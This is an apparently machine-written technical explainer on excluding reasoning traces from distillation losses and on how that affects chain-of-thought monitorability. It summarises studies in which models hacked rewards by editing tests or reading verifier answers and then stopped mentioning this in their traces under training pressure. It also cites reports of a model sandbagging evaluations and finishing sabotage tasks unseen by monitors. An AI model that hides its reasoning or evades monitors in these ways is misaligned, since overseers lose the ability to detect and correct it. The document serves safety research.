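# Keeping reasoning traces out of the distillation loss: effects on accuracy and monitorability

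## Reasoning traces, monitoring and distillation

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers often use it to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. When the teacher is a reasoning model, the student imitates a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought) followed by a visible response. The trace is usually much longer than the response.

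Safety researchers also read traces, or have other models read them, for signs that a system is cheating or deceiving its users. Many worry that training on traces will make them less informative. A developer can leave the trace out of the distillation loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the student learns only from the visible part of the output. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much accuracy the student loses and how much it helps keep traces informative.

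### Language models and their traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. For example, after "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The model writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating.

Training improves these predictions. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad, and a program lowers it by changing the model's internal settings in small steps called updates. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically prompts paired with responses for the model to copy. The loss normally counts only the response tokens, because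 the model needs to read prompts but not write them. Developers can leave the tokens of a reasoning trace out of the loss in the same way.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, or another language model.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a trace before answering. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common recipe as fine-tuning on long traces, called a "cold start", followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. According to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026), traces tend to get longer during reinforcement learning, which improves accuracy but uses more computation on each question.

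The fine-tuning stage trains the model to copy a finished trace token by token. The reinforcement learning stage rewards outcomes and does not supervise the trace, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Whatever wording tends to precede a correct answer becomes more probable, even if the developer has no preference about the wording.

### Distillation

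In offline distillation, the teacher writes texts in advance and the student trains on them, much as in ordinary fine-tuning. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that these texts are complete and include the thinking steps. The student can learn from the tokens that the teacher picked, or from the full set of probabilities that the teacher assigned at each position. Both versions have the same target, and in both the student practises only in situations that the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, nothing in its training covers what to do next, and the errors compound over a long text.

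On-policy distillation removes that mismatch because the student writes the text. The teacher scores every token by comparing its own probability for that token with the student's. Thinking Machines compared the methods to ways of learning chess. Offline distillation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. On-policy distillation is like playing with a coach who grades each move.

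In one of the company's examples, a small student model was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning, but it gave the wrong final answer no penalty because that answer was entirely predictable from what the student had already written. This is only one example, and the student was an ordinary chat model that reasoned in its visible output, with no separate trace. Still, it suggests that much of a teacher's useful feedback may be on the reasoning, and that a loss covering only the answer could provide little correction.

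Developers have good reason to want on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines cites results from the team that built Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The team started with a student model that scored 55.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems after offline distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

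Developers normally include the trace in the loss in both forms of distillation. In the standard offline pipeline, the student learns from prompts, traces and answers together. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* notes that the student can also learn to write long, unnecessary traces like the teacher's. Most researchers who have experimented with training on less of the trace were motivated more by this waste than by concern for monitoring.

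### Why monitors read traces

A monitor is a person or a model that reads a system's traces or actions to detect misbehaviour. Typically, one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from the trace. In a simple example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes in its trace that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out.

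OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring reasoning traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Suppose an agent has to repair a program until it passes its tests, and it edits the tests instead. The edit might look like routine maintenance in a log of commands, but it would be much harder to mistake for that if the trace laid out the plan.

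The models in wide use today cannot carry out a long series of dependent reasoning steps without writing some of them down, according to the *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI. If a harmful plan takes hard thinking, some of that thinking should therefore appear in the trace, though a harmful act that takes little thought may not appear there. The Forum also conceded that traces are not guaranteed to reflect a model's internal computation, and it recommended monitoring them as one layer of defence among several.

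OpenAI raised the concern about training on traces as early as September 2024. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, which announced its first reasoning model, o1, it wrote that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the trace if monitoring was to work. In March 2025 Baker and colleagues published evidence from an experiment at the company in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could earn its reward by cheating the tests, and they used a second model to monitor its traces. The traces often mentioned the cheating explicitly. Baker and colleagues then changed the reward to penalise the model whenever its trace showed an intention to cheat, as judged by the second model. With enough of this training, much of the cheating continued but the traces stopped mentioning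 it, which left the monitor without evidence.

That result supports the advice to leave traces alone, and the Frontier Model Forum cites it in calling trace monitoring a fragile capability. However, Baker and colleagues penalised particular thoughts during reinforcement learning. They did not train a student model to copy a teacher's traces, so their finding may not apply to distillation.

The Frontier Model Forum drew up a norm that developers should, all else equal, "prefer not to train CoTs to 'look nice'" (CoT stands for chain of thought). The norm allows for exceptions. Process supervision, in which a grader scores the reasoning step by step, trains the trace but might make a model safer, and the forum left open that future research could favour it even if it somewhat reduced monitorability.

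### What developers do and disclose

OpenAI has since recommended that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, to prevent models from evading trace monitoring, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The recommendation appears in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, a first list of practices for the structured safety arguments that OpenAI wants developers to provide before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is a recommendation, so it does not establish how OpenAI trained any particular model, and it covers only reinforcement learning.

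Meanwhile, the traces have become less useful for monitoring. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly deployed model, that monitorability had decreased relative to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over the content of its traces and was less likely to include incriminating information in them. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model's system card called the decline "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

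Most of these findings come from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text about something else, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The overview does not attribute the decline to any one part of the training.

OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests some possible causes of the decline in monitorability. It found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase a model's control over its trace. A teacher's text is model-generated data, so the second finding is closely relevant to distillation. But the researchers themselves describe control over the trace as an imperfect proxy for monitorability. AISI also reported a decline in December 2026,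 when it said that several of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its own pre-release tests of models.

Developers of open-weight models publish a good deal about their training, but most leave unclear how much pressure they put on reasoning traces. DeepSeek discloses the most. To make its R1 model, it first fine-tuned on traces collected from an earlier model and filtered for readability. It then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers and for traces that kept to one language. For a second round of fine-tuning, it removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. In the last stage, one model graded helpfulness from the output alone, while another graded harmlessness from both the output and the trace. Training therefore put pressure on R1's traces at every stage, and the harmlessness grader is close to what OpenAI now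 advises against.

MiniMax reported training the traces of its M1 model heavily against a reward model. The reward model turned out to favour length, and MiniMax had to recalibrate it repeatedly as M1 exploited the bias.

Other developers have published little about how training affected their models' traces. Alibaba removed traces from Qwen3's fine-tuning data if they showed guesswork or disagreed with the final answer, though both might have been useful to a monitor. It did not specify whether the later preference training, which rewards responses that people or other models favour, applied to the trace. Nvidia, for Llama Nemotron, and Moonshot, for Kimi K2, did not make clear whether their reward models could read the reasoning. Zhipu trained three specialised models for GLM-4.5, for reasoning, chat and agent work, and distilled them into one, but it also left unclear what pressure the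 traces were under. All of these models are from 2025, and practice may have changed since. But nearly all such developers fine-tuned on selected traces, which puts pressure on the trace whether or not a grader reads it.

### Does a rule about grading cover distillation?

If a model is rewarded by a grader that reads its reasoning traces, it can learn to satisfy the grader by rewording the traces without changing its behavior. A distillation loss rewards the student for resembling the teacher, so if the teacher's traces state plainly what the teacher is doing, the student may well learn to do the same. But if a developer first removes the traces that admit to a shortcut and keeps others in which the teacher takes the shortcut without mentioning it, the student learns to take shortcuts without mentioning them, even though no grader has read any of the student's traces.

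A rule against grading traces therefore does not settle whether a developer may distil them. The Frontier Model Forum's wording arguably leans towards allowing it, because the Forum asks developers to avoid training the trace for purposes other than improving outputs and actions, and most distillation is meant to improve outputs.

Leaving traces out of the loss matters because they usually make up most of the training text. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) points out that when the loss is an average over tokens, a long trace gives the student many more positions to learn from than the answer does. If a teacher writes 3,000 tokens of trace and 1,000 tokens of answer, leaving out the trace discards three quarters of the loss's terms, and with them three quarters of the teacher's token-by-token guidance. One question is whether a student can still become accurate without that guidance. Another is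 whether a monitor would learn more from the student's traces than it would have otherwise, since the same network writes the trace and the answer, and every update on the answer changes that network.

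## Ways to keep a trace out of the loss

To leave a trace out of the distillation loss, a developer has to identify where the trace ends and the visible part begins. Models such as Qwen3 make this easy by writing a special token at each end of the trace. We write $x$ for the prompt, $z$ for the trace and $a$ for the visible part, so the whole response is $y = (z, a)$. For an agent that works in several turns, $x$ also includes everything from earlier turns, and $a$ is usually some prose and a command.

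### The two distillation losses

At each position $t$ in a response, the teacher gives every possible next token $v$ a probability, $\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ means the response so far. The student gives it another, $\pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$. Developers usually measure the gap between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they move apart. It comes in two directions. Offline distillation typically uses the forward KL:

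$$\ell_t^{\text{forward}} = \sum_v \pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The teacher's probabilities weight this loss, so it is large wherever the student gives a low probability to a token that has a high probability under the teacher. Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling the Essence*, combined it in equal parts with the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $-\log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which depends only on the actual next token in the text. Most of their training texts came from DeepSeek-R1, while the probabilities came from Qwen3 models. The "teacher" in offline distillation can therefore be two models, one that writes the trace and another that scores it.

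On-policy distillation usually uses the reverse KL, which swaps the two models:

$$\ell_t^{\text{reverse}} = \sum_v \pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{\pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The student's probabilities now weight the loss. This heavily penalises the student for favouring tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, but only lightly for ignoring some of the things the teacher might have written. The student therefore tends to settle on one of the teacher's ways of responding instead of covering all of them.

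A model's vocabulary is so large that computing the whole sum at every position takes a great deal of memory. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Muted Distillation*, and Thinking Machines both estimate the reverse KL from the one token that the student actually wrote. This gives a signal for each token, where both probabilities still depend on the prompt and the response so far:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t)$$

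If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the signal is about −1.6 and training makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are swapped, the signal is +1.6 and training makes the token more likely. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the result as a form of reinforcement learning in which $A_t$ replaces the reward and has a separate value for each token.

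In Thinking Machines' version, each token's signal changes only that token's probability. Many reinforcement learning methods also pass credit back from later tokens to earlier ones. If a developer did that here, a poor score on the answer would lower the probability of the trace that led to it. To keep the trace out of the loss, the developer would have to apply the mask after passing the credit back.

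### The loss mask

The loss mask gives each token a number $m_t$, which is one if the token counts and zero if it does not. The loss for a response is then

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_t m_t \, \ell_t}{\sum_t m_t}$$

where $\ell_t$ is whichever token loss the developer has chosen. Trace exclusion sets $m_t = 0$ for every token in $z$.

Training programs already use masks for other purposes. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), for example, describes fine-tuning a model that uses tools to work on images. The training mask has ones on the model's reasoning and tool calls, and zeros on the user's messages and the tool outputs. Excluding the trace would only mean changing the ones on the reasoning to zeros.

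Masking leaves the trace in the training text. Chen and colleagues ran the whole example through the student, so the student could still use the masked tokens when predicting the ones that counted towards the loss. They contrast this with truncation, in which the dropped tokens never enter the model. Truncation therefore saves computation that masking still requires. A student trained with masked traces practises answering after a trace but gets no direct practice at writing one. In offline distillation, those traces also come from the teacher rather than the student.

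### Whose trace it is and who reads it

A developer who excludes the trace from the loss still has to choose where the trace in the student's context comes from, whether to include it in the teacher's context, and which visible tokens to include in the loss.

In offline distillation, the training text already includes the trace. Chen and colleagues tested computing the loss on six combinations of prompt, trace and answer, one of which was the answer alone. In that case, the teacher and student still had the trace in context when predicting the answer.

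In on-policy distillation, the student generates its visible output with its own trace in context. The teacher can be given the trace too, and Zhang and colleagues tried this with the loss on the visible output only. One drawback is that a teacher given the reasoning behind a bad action may assign that action a high probability, and so penalize it little. Similarly, the teacher in Thinking Machines' frying-pan example gave the wrong final answer no penalty. Before training the student, Zhang and colleagues measured the KL over the first eight visible tokens. It averaged about 0.10 when the teacher had the trace in context and 0.35 when it did not.

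They therefore proposed a blind teacher. Their method, Muted Distillation, puts an empty thinking block in the teacher's context where the student's trace would be, and leaves the student's own context alone. With $|a|$ for the number of visible tokens and $\varnothing$ for the empty block, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{blind}} = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t \in a} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, z, a_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, \varnothing, a_{<t})\big)$$

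averaged over responses that the student writes.

The two models now predict from different information. Suppose the student works out in its trace that the figure it needs is in the 1948 file, and then opens that file. A blind teacher is given only the choice of file and may score it low. Zhang and colleagues accept this drawback. They compared the updates that the two kinds of teacher would make to the visible tokens, and found that these usually pointed in similar directions but were broadly opposite in 10% of turns. They also tried having the teacher write its own trace before scoring the student's visible part, which takes more compute and did worse.

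The last option is to train without any trace in the student's context. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), by Kalwar, Palod and colleagues, uses two copies of one model. The teacher copy reads the problem and a trace it wrote earlier. The student copy reads only the problem and responds with its thinking mode off. The loss covers the student's whole response, because there is no trace to leave out. Kalwar and colleagues call the teacher's trace "masked" because the student cannot see it; the method uses no loss mask. In a variant, the teacher sees only the first part of its trace. The student then tends to write out the rest of the reasoning itself, and the loss covers that reasoning, so only the fully masked version trains the student to do without a trace.

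In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in which they gave the teacher a reference solution. They switched the student's thinking off during training and back on for evaluation, so it generated traces only during evaluation.

| Variant | Trace in the student's context | What the teacher reads | Tokens in the loss | Example |
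|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's trace, masked | Written in advance by a teacher | The same trace | Answer | Chen and colleagues |
| Student's trace, teacher reads it | Written by the student | The same trace | Visible part | Zhang and colleagues |
| Student's trace, blind teacher | Written by the student | An empty block | Visible part | Zhang and colleagues |
| No trace | None | Its own earlier trace, or a reference solution | Whole response | Kalwar and colleagues; Kaur and colleagues |

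These researchers all had aims other than protecting monitoring. Chen and colleagues wanted cheaper training. Zhang and colleagues wanted models that write less, as did Kalwar and colleagues. Kaur and colleagues wanted to know whether reasoning models can usefully teach themselves.

The choice of visible tokens matters most for agents. Zhang and colleagues normally trained the whole visible part, but in some versions they trained only the command and left out the prose before it. This could make a significant difference for monitoring, because an agent often explains itself in that prose. A developer who excludes the trace but trains the prose still puts direct pressure on an explanation that a monitor would want to read. In one command-only version, they also deleted the student's trace from its context before computing the student's probabilities, so that version combines the methods in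 the last two rows of the table.

A method can also exclude the trace from the teacher's score but still include it in the update. *ActionOPD* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compares the student's actions with those of a teacher whose probabilities are unavailable. At each step, the student writes four responses and the teacher writes three. A program, helped by a language model, checks whether each student response takes the same action as any of the teacher's. It compares only the actions, not the reasoning. But the resulting reward applies to every token in the student's response, so it puts direct pressure on the trace. If a response matches one of the teacher's actions, training makes its trace more likely too.

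*SAPD* (2026) shows the same distinction in a different training method. It compared scoring an agent's steps from the action tokens alone with scoring them from the whole response, and found that using the action tokens alone worked better. Both versions updated the whole response, so a developer whose teacher judges only actions may still be training on the trace.

### How masking changes the weight of the visible part

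In an invented example, a student writes eight trace tokens and two visible tokens. The log-ratio $\log \pi_S - \log \pi_T$, which is the negative of the signal $A_t$, is 0.05 on each trace token and 0.30 on each visible token. The student and teacher therefore nearly agree about the reasoning and disagree more about the answer.

If a trace has eight tokens with a loss of 0.05 each and the response has two tokens with a loss of 0.30 each, the average loss over all ten tokens is $(8 \times 0.05 + 2 \times 0.30)/10 = 0.10$. Masking the trace triples the average to $(2 \times 0.30)/2 = 0.30$, although the student has not changed. A developer therefore cannot compare a masked loss with an unmasked one to see which of two students is closer to the teacher.

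The number by which the developer divides, called the normaliser, also sets how much each token counts. Each visible token has a weight of one tenth in the full loss and one half in the masked loss. Switching from the full loss to the masked loss therefore removes the trace from the loss and also makes each visible token count five times as much. If the student then behaves differently, either change could be responsible. The developer could separate the two by masking the trace but still dividing by ten, which gives a loss of 0.06 and keeps the weight of each visible token at one tenth.

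*Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a compromise. Its researchers found that a plain average over tokens lets the longer trace dominate, so they average the trace and the answer separately and then mix the two averages:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda) \times \text{trace average} + \lambda \times \text{answer average}$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which in the invented example gives $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.175$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would exclude the trace from the loss, and any lower value leaves some direct pressure on it.

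| Loss in the invented example | Value | Weight of each trace token | Weight of each visible token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, divided by ten | 0.10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Trace masked, divided by ten | 0.06 | 0 | 1/10 |
| Trace masked, divided by two | 0.30 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Trace and answer averaged separately, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.175 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

The proportions are realistic for an agent, since traces made up 79% of the response tokens in the turns that Zhang and colleagues examined. The effect of a fivefold weight depends on the optimiser, the part of the training program that turns the loss into updates. Zhang and colleagues used Adam, a common optimiser that scales each update according to the size of recent ones. If every loss in a training run were five times as large, Adam would mostly cancel the difference. But it would not cancel the increase in the visible tokens' relative weight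 when the masked loss removes the much larger number of trace tokens from each update.

The normaliser also determines how much each response counts. Zhang and colleagues average over all the counted tokens in a batch, the group of responses processed before each update. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) averages within each response first and then across responses. Suppose a batch contains only the two-token answer above and an answer of 198 visible tokens. The first method gives the short answer 1% of the total weight, and the second gives it half. Two developers who both mask the trace can therefore give the same answer very different weights in training.

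### Where the trace begins and ends

A single token marks the end of the trace, and the student stops reasoning when it generates that token. Zhang and colleagues start the visible part after this marker, and *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* also counts it as part of the trace. If a developer masks the trace under this definition, the student gets no direct training on when to stop reasoning.

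A developer could count the marker as visible instead, but this may not help much in on-policy distillation, where the student learns only from the tokens it writes. If the student never closes a trace, there is no closing marker for the teacher to score. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), a reasoning teacher scored about a hundred responses from each of several small students. The teacher agreed with the students' decisions to close their traces, but it gave almost no signal to stop in responses that hit the length limit. A blind teacher would be even less useful, because it sees an empty block in place of the trace and cannot tell whether the student has thought for long enough.

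A response that never closes its trace has no visible part, so a loss that masks the trace has nothing to train on. The program has to skip such responses to avoid dividing by zero. When one part is missing, *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* gives all the weight to the other. That is sensible when both parts count, but a developer who wanted to exclude traces would have to change this rule, or the student would train on the traces it failed to finish.

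The loss should also exclude the opening thinking marker when the student does not write it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two language models whose surrounding software adds this marker when thinking is on. When thinking is off, the software adds only a closing marker, and the developers kept empty thinking blocks out of the fine-tuning data. A model trained this way might give odd probabilities after the empty block that Zhang and colleagues use, so a developer using it as a blind teacher would probably do better to switch thinking off in the model's own format.

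Tool outputs are simpler, because developers should always mask them. When an agent runs a command, the program inserts the result into the conversation, so neither the student nor the teacher wrote it. Verma (2026) warns in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a student trained on these tokens learns to predict test logs. The usual mask has a one for each token the model wrote and a zero for each token from a tool. Trace exclusion also gives each reasoning token a zero, so only the agent's prose and commands count toward the loss.

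Verma also advises giving the teacher and student an identical rendering of the conversation, because otherwise the program may compare the wrong tokens without warning. Using a blind teacher deliberately breaks this rule. Its context is shorter than the student's by the length of the trace, so the program has to match visible tokens by their order in the visible part, not by their position in the whole text.

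Agents also carry traces over from earlier turns. The Laguna models keep all their previous traces in context, so by the tenth turn the model can read nine old traces before writing a new one. A developer who excludes traces from the loss has to mask the old ones as well. To keep the teacher blind, the developer also has to hide every trace from it, because a teacher that could read the first nine would have most of the student's reasoning in its context. Zhang and colleagues replace every trace in the teacher's context with an empty block, while the student keeps its own. The teacher can still read the student's earlier prose and commands, so it may pick up some of the reasoning from them.

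### What trace exclusion is not

Shortening a trace does not keep it out of the loss. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues kept only the first half of each training example, counting from the start of the prompt. In their largest data set, the average example was 5% prompt, 77% trace and 19% answer. Cutting it in half removes the whole answer and leaves almost nothing but trace. This reduces the compute needed for training, but it puts nearly all of the direct training pressure on the trace.

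Other methods pick out the most informative tokens in a trace. *Finding the Evidence* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) identifies the points where the student is unsure how to continue, and then the intermediate steps that support those decisions. In a geometry example from *TTPO* (2026), coordinate values get almost no weight, while the statement that places an unknown point gets a lot. These methods use fewer trace tokens, but the ones they keep might be the most important to a monitor, since they could include a decision to cheat. Masking even a few tokens can also have a large effect. Kong and colleagues trained an agent on household tasks and dropped only 5% of the token positions from the loss. The agent's accuracy on a separate customer-service test rose from 11.5% to 29.9%, though it learned somewhat less about the household tasks.

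*Hide to See* (2026), a paper on models that handle images, uses "mask" in yet another sense. It stops the student from looking back at the most influential parts of the trace when predicting the next token, so that the student has to rely more on the picture. This attention mask controls what the student can read, whereas a loss mask controls which predictions count toward the loss.

Finally, some companies hide their models' traces from customers, partly to make the models harder to copy. A developer who distils from such a model may see only its visible responses. The student then can't copy the teacher's traces, but training may still put direct pressure on the student's own traces. The method of Yuan and colleagues, for example, needs only the teacher's responses, but it updates every token of the student's reasoning.

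## What pressure remains on a trace that carries no loss

The argument for trace exclusion is that training pressure can make traces less informative, and masking removes one source of that pressure, the distillation loss on the trace. If this is true, masking should leave a student's traces more useful to a monitor than training on the whole response would.

Baker and colleagues' experiment shows that a penalty can damage traces. Imitating a teacher puts a different kind of pressure on a student's traces and could make them more or less candid. Masking the trace may not remove all of this pressure, because training on the visible output can still change the trace.

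### How imitation differs from a penalty

A model can escape a penalty by rewording its trace, whereas a distillation loss gives it a target to match. Suppose an agent about to edit a failing test could state the plan openly in its trace, describe it as routine maintenance or leave it out. If the teacher states the plan openly 90% of the time and chooses each alternative 5% of the time, the student's loss is lowest when it does the same, and rises if it leaves the plan out more often.

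This suggests that imitating a candid teacher is safe and might even help. *Learning to Be Monitored* describes distilling traces for this purpose from a teacher given extra instructions to explain in its trace how it used a particular part of the prompt. The loss covers both traces and answers, and masking the traces would defeat the method's purpose.

Other researchers are warier of any training on traces. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, attribute this view to earlier work that calls monitoring fragile because any pressure against traces may obscure them. They think developers can prevent this with the right training. Imitation could still do harm, although it does not discourage candour as a penalty does.

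A student may not copy all of its teacher's habits. Suppose the teacher mentions a shortcut in only 30% of the traces where it uses one. A student that matched this proportion would have no loss, but a small student might only be able to learn to always mention the shortcut or always omit it. Under the reverse KL, always omitting it would give a loss of $\log(1/0.7) \approx 0.36$, and always mentioning it would give $\log(1/0.3) \approx 1.20$. Training would therefore favour omission, and a monitor that relied on these mentions would catch 30% of the teacher's shortcuts and none of the student's. The forward KL is less prone to this because it penalises such omissions heavily.

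A student can also learn to write like the teacher without learning to reason like it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues describe the trace as an intermediate step that a model learns to use to produce its output and that a monitor reuses for a different purpose. A loss on the trace rewards resemblance to the teacher whether or not the student's answer depends on the trace. A weak student might copy the teacher's reasoning fluently but reach its answer some other way, and its trace would then mislead a monitor.

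In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student has started, so the target is not a trace the teacher would write on its own. Zhang and colleagues found that, when given part of a student's trace, the teacher assigned roughly twice the probability to hesitation words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the loss trains the student toward those higher probabilities. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that students can also improve their scores by exploiting response length, without reasoning any better.

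Baker and colleagues' penalty was so damaging because it gave the model an incentive to hide things, and none of these problems does that. Whether a loss on the trace hurts monitoring therefore depends mostly on how candid the teacher's traces are. Masking gives up a chance to improve the student's traces if the teacher's are more candid, but protects the student from copying the teacher's if they are less candid.

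### What masking removes from the update

Masking removes the loss on the trace tokens. A loss on the visible part alone may still train the trace, depending on how the training program computes its updates.

Let $\theta$ stand for the student's parameters, the internal settings that training changes. For a prompt $x$, the student writes the trace $z$ with probability $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$. Let $D_\theta(x, z)$ be the average loss on the visible part after that trace. Averaged over every trace the student might write, the loss is

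$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, D_\theta(x, z)$$

A change in $\theta$ affects both factors, because it changes which traces the student writes and also how the student continues after each one. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, therefore has two terms. Using the product rule and the identity $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, we get

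$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla D_\theta(x, z)\big]}_{\text{through the visible tokens}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[D_\theta(x, z)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]}_{\text{through the trace}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ means the average over traces that the student writes. Training moves the parameters against the gradient. The visible term brings the student's visible tokens closer to the teacher's, taking each trace as given. The trace term makes a trace less likely if a high loss on the visible part tends to come after it.

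Suppose a student writes a candid trace half the time and a silent one otherwise. The visible loss averages 0.6 after the candid trace and 0.2 after the silent one, perhaps because an agent that has just thought about editing a test tends to mention it in its prose, and the teacher's prose would not. The overall loss is 0.4. The student could lower it by writing better prose after either trace. It could also lower it toward 0.2 by writing the silent trace more often, without changing how it continues after either one. The trace term pushes the student to do this, even though the loss covers no trace tokens.

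Masked distillation drops the trace term. The program samples a trace, treats it as fixed text and computes an update from the visible tokens alone:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \sum_{t \in a} A_t\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, z, a_{<t})$$

Here $A_t$ is the per-token signal, and the probability of the trace does not appear. In the example, training would push both the 0.6 and the 0.2 down, but the update would not reinforce the silent trace for leading to a lower loss.

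Offline distillation has no trace term to drop. The teacher wrote the traces in advance, so the student's parameters don't affect which ones appear in training.

The common per-token form of on-policy distillation also leaves out the trace term when nothing is masked, since each token's signal changes only that token's probability. The pressure on the trace comes from the scores on its own tokens. Zhang and colleagues computed the gradients from the trace tokens and the other tokens separately for 630 turns of an untrained student. The trace tokens had the larger gradient in 93% of turns, typically by a factor of 5.5. Masking the trace therefore removes most of the gradient that would otherwise go into each update.

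Reinforcement learning on outputs is different. If $R(a)$ is a reward that depends only on the visible part, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps both terms, because the term for the trace is how a model learns which reasoning leads to correct answers. Through that term, a grader can put direct pressure on a trace it never reads, so OpenAI's advice to keep graders from seeing the reasoning does not remove this pressure.

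| Training method | Scores on the trace tokens themselves | Trace becomes more or less likely because of the visible part's score | Updates from visible tokens change the network that writes traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation, whole response, per-token signal | Yes | No | Yes |
| On-policy distillation, trace masked, per-token signal | No | No | Yes |
| Offline distillation, trace masked | No | No | Yes |
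| Reinforcement learning, grader reads only outputs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, grader also reads traces | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Masked distillation drops the trace term from the loss, so that term can't teach the student to write traces that leave out its reasoning, but it also can't teach the student to write traces that lead to better answers.

### Training on outputs can change traces

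In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2026) tested whether penalising outputs could make traces less informative. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for completing a task and penalise them if the output showed some property. They ran the same check on the traces but never used the result in training. In early results from the group's 2025 research note, *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a model penalised for mentioning in its output that it had cheated also left this out of its reasoning.

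The paper covers three settings, with results averaged over ten runs. In the first, Qwen3-8B had to solve a reasoning problem over several turns in a computer terminal and submit its answer to a Python script. The researchers randomised the correct answer, so the model could reliably succeed only by opening the script and reading the answer. One version of the penalty applied when the output contained the word "verifier", and another used a language model to judge whether the output discussed reading the verifier's code. With either penalty, the model nearly always submitted the right answer, but its traces less often mentioned reading the script.

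In another setting, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were again random. The prompt included a hint that revealed the answer, for example by attributing it to a professor. The penalty applied if a language model judged that the output mentioned the hint. Qwen3-4B kept using the hints, but its traces mentioned them much less often.

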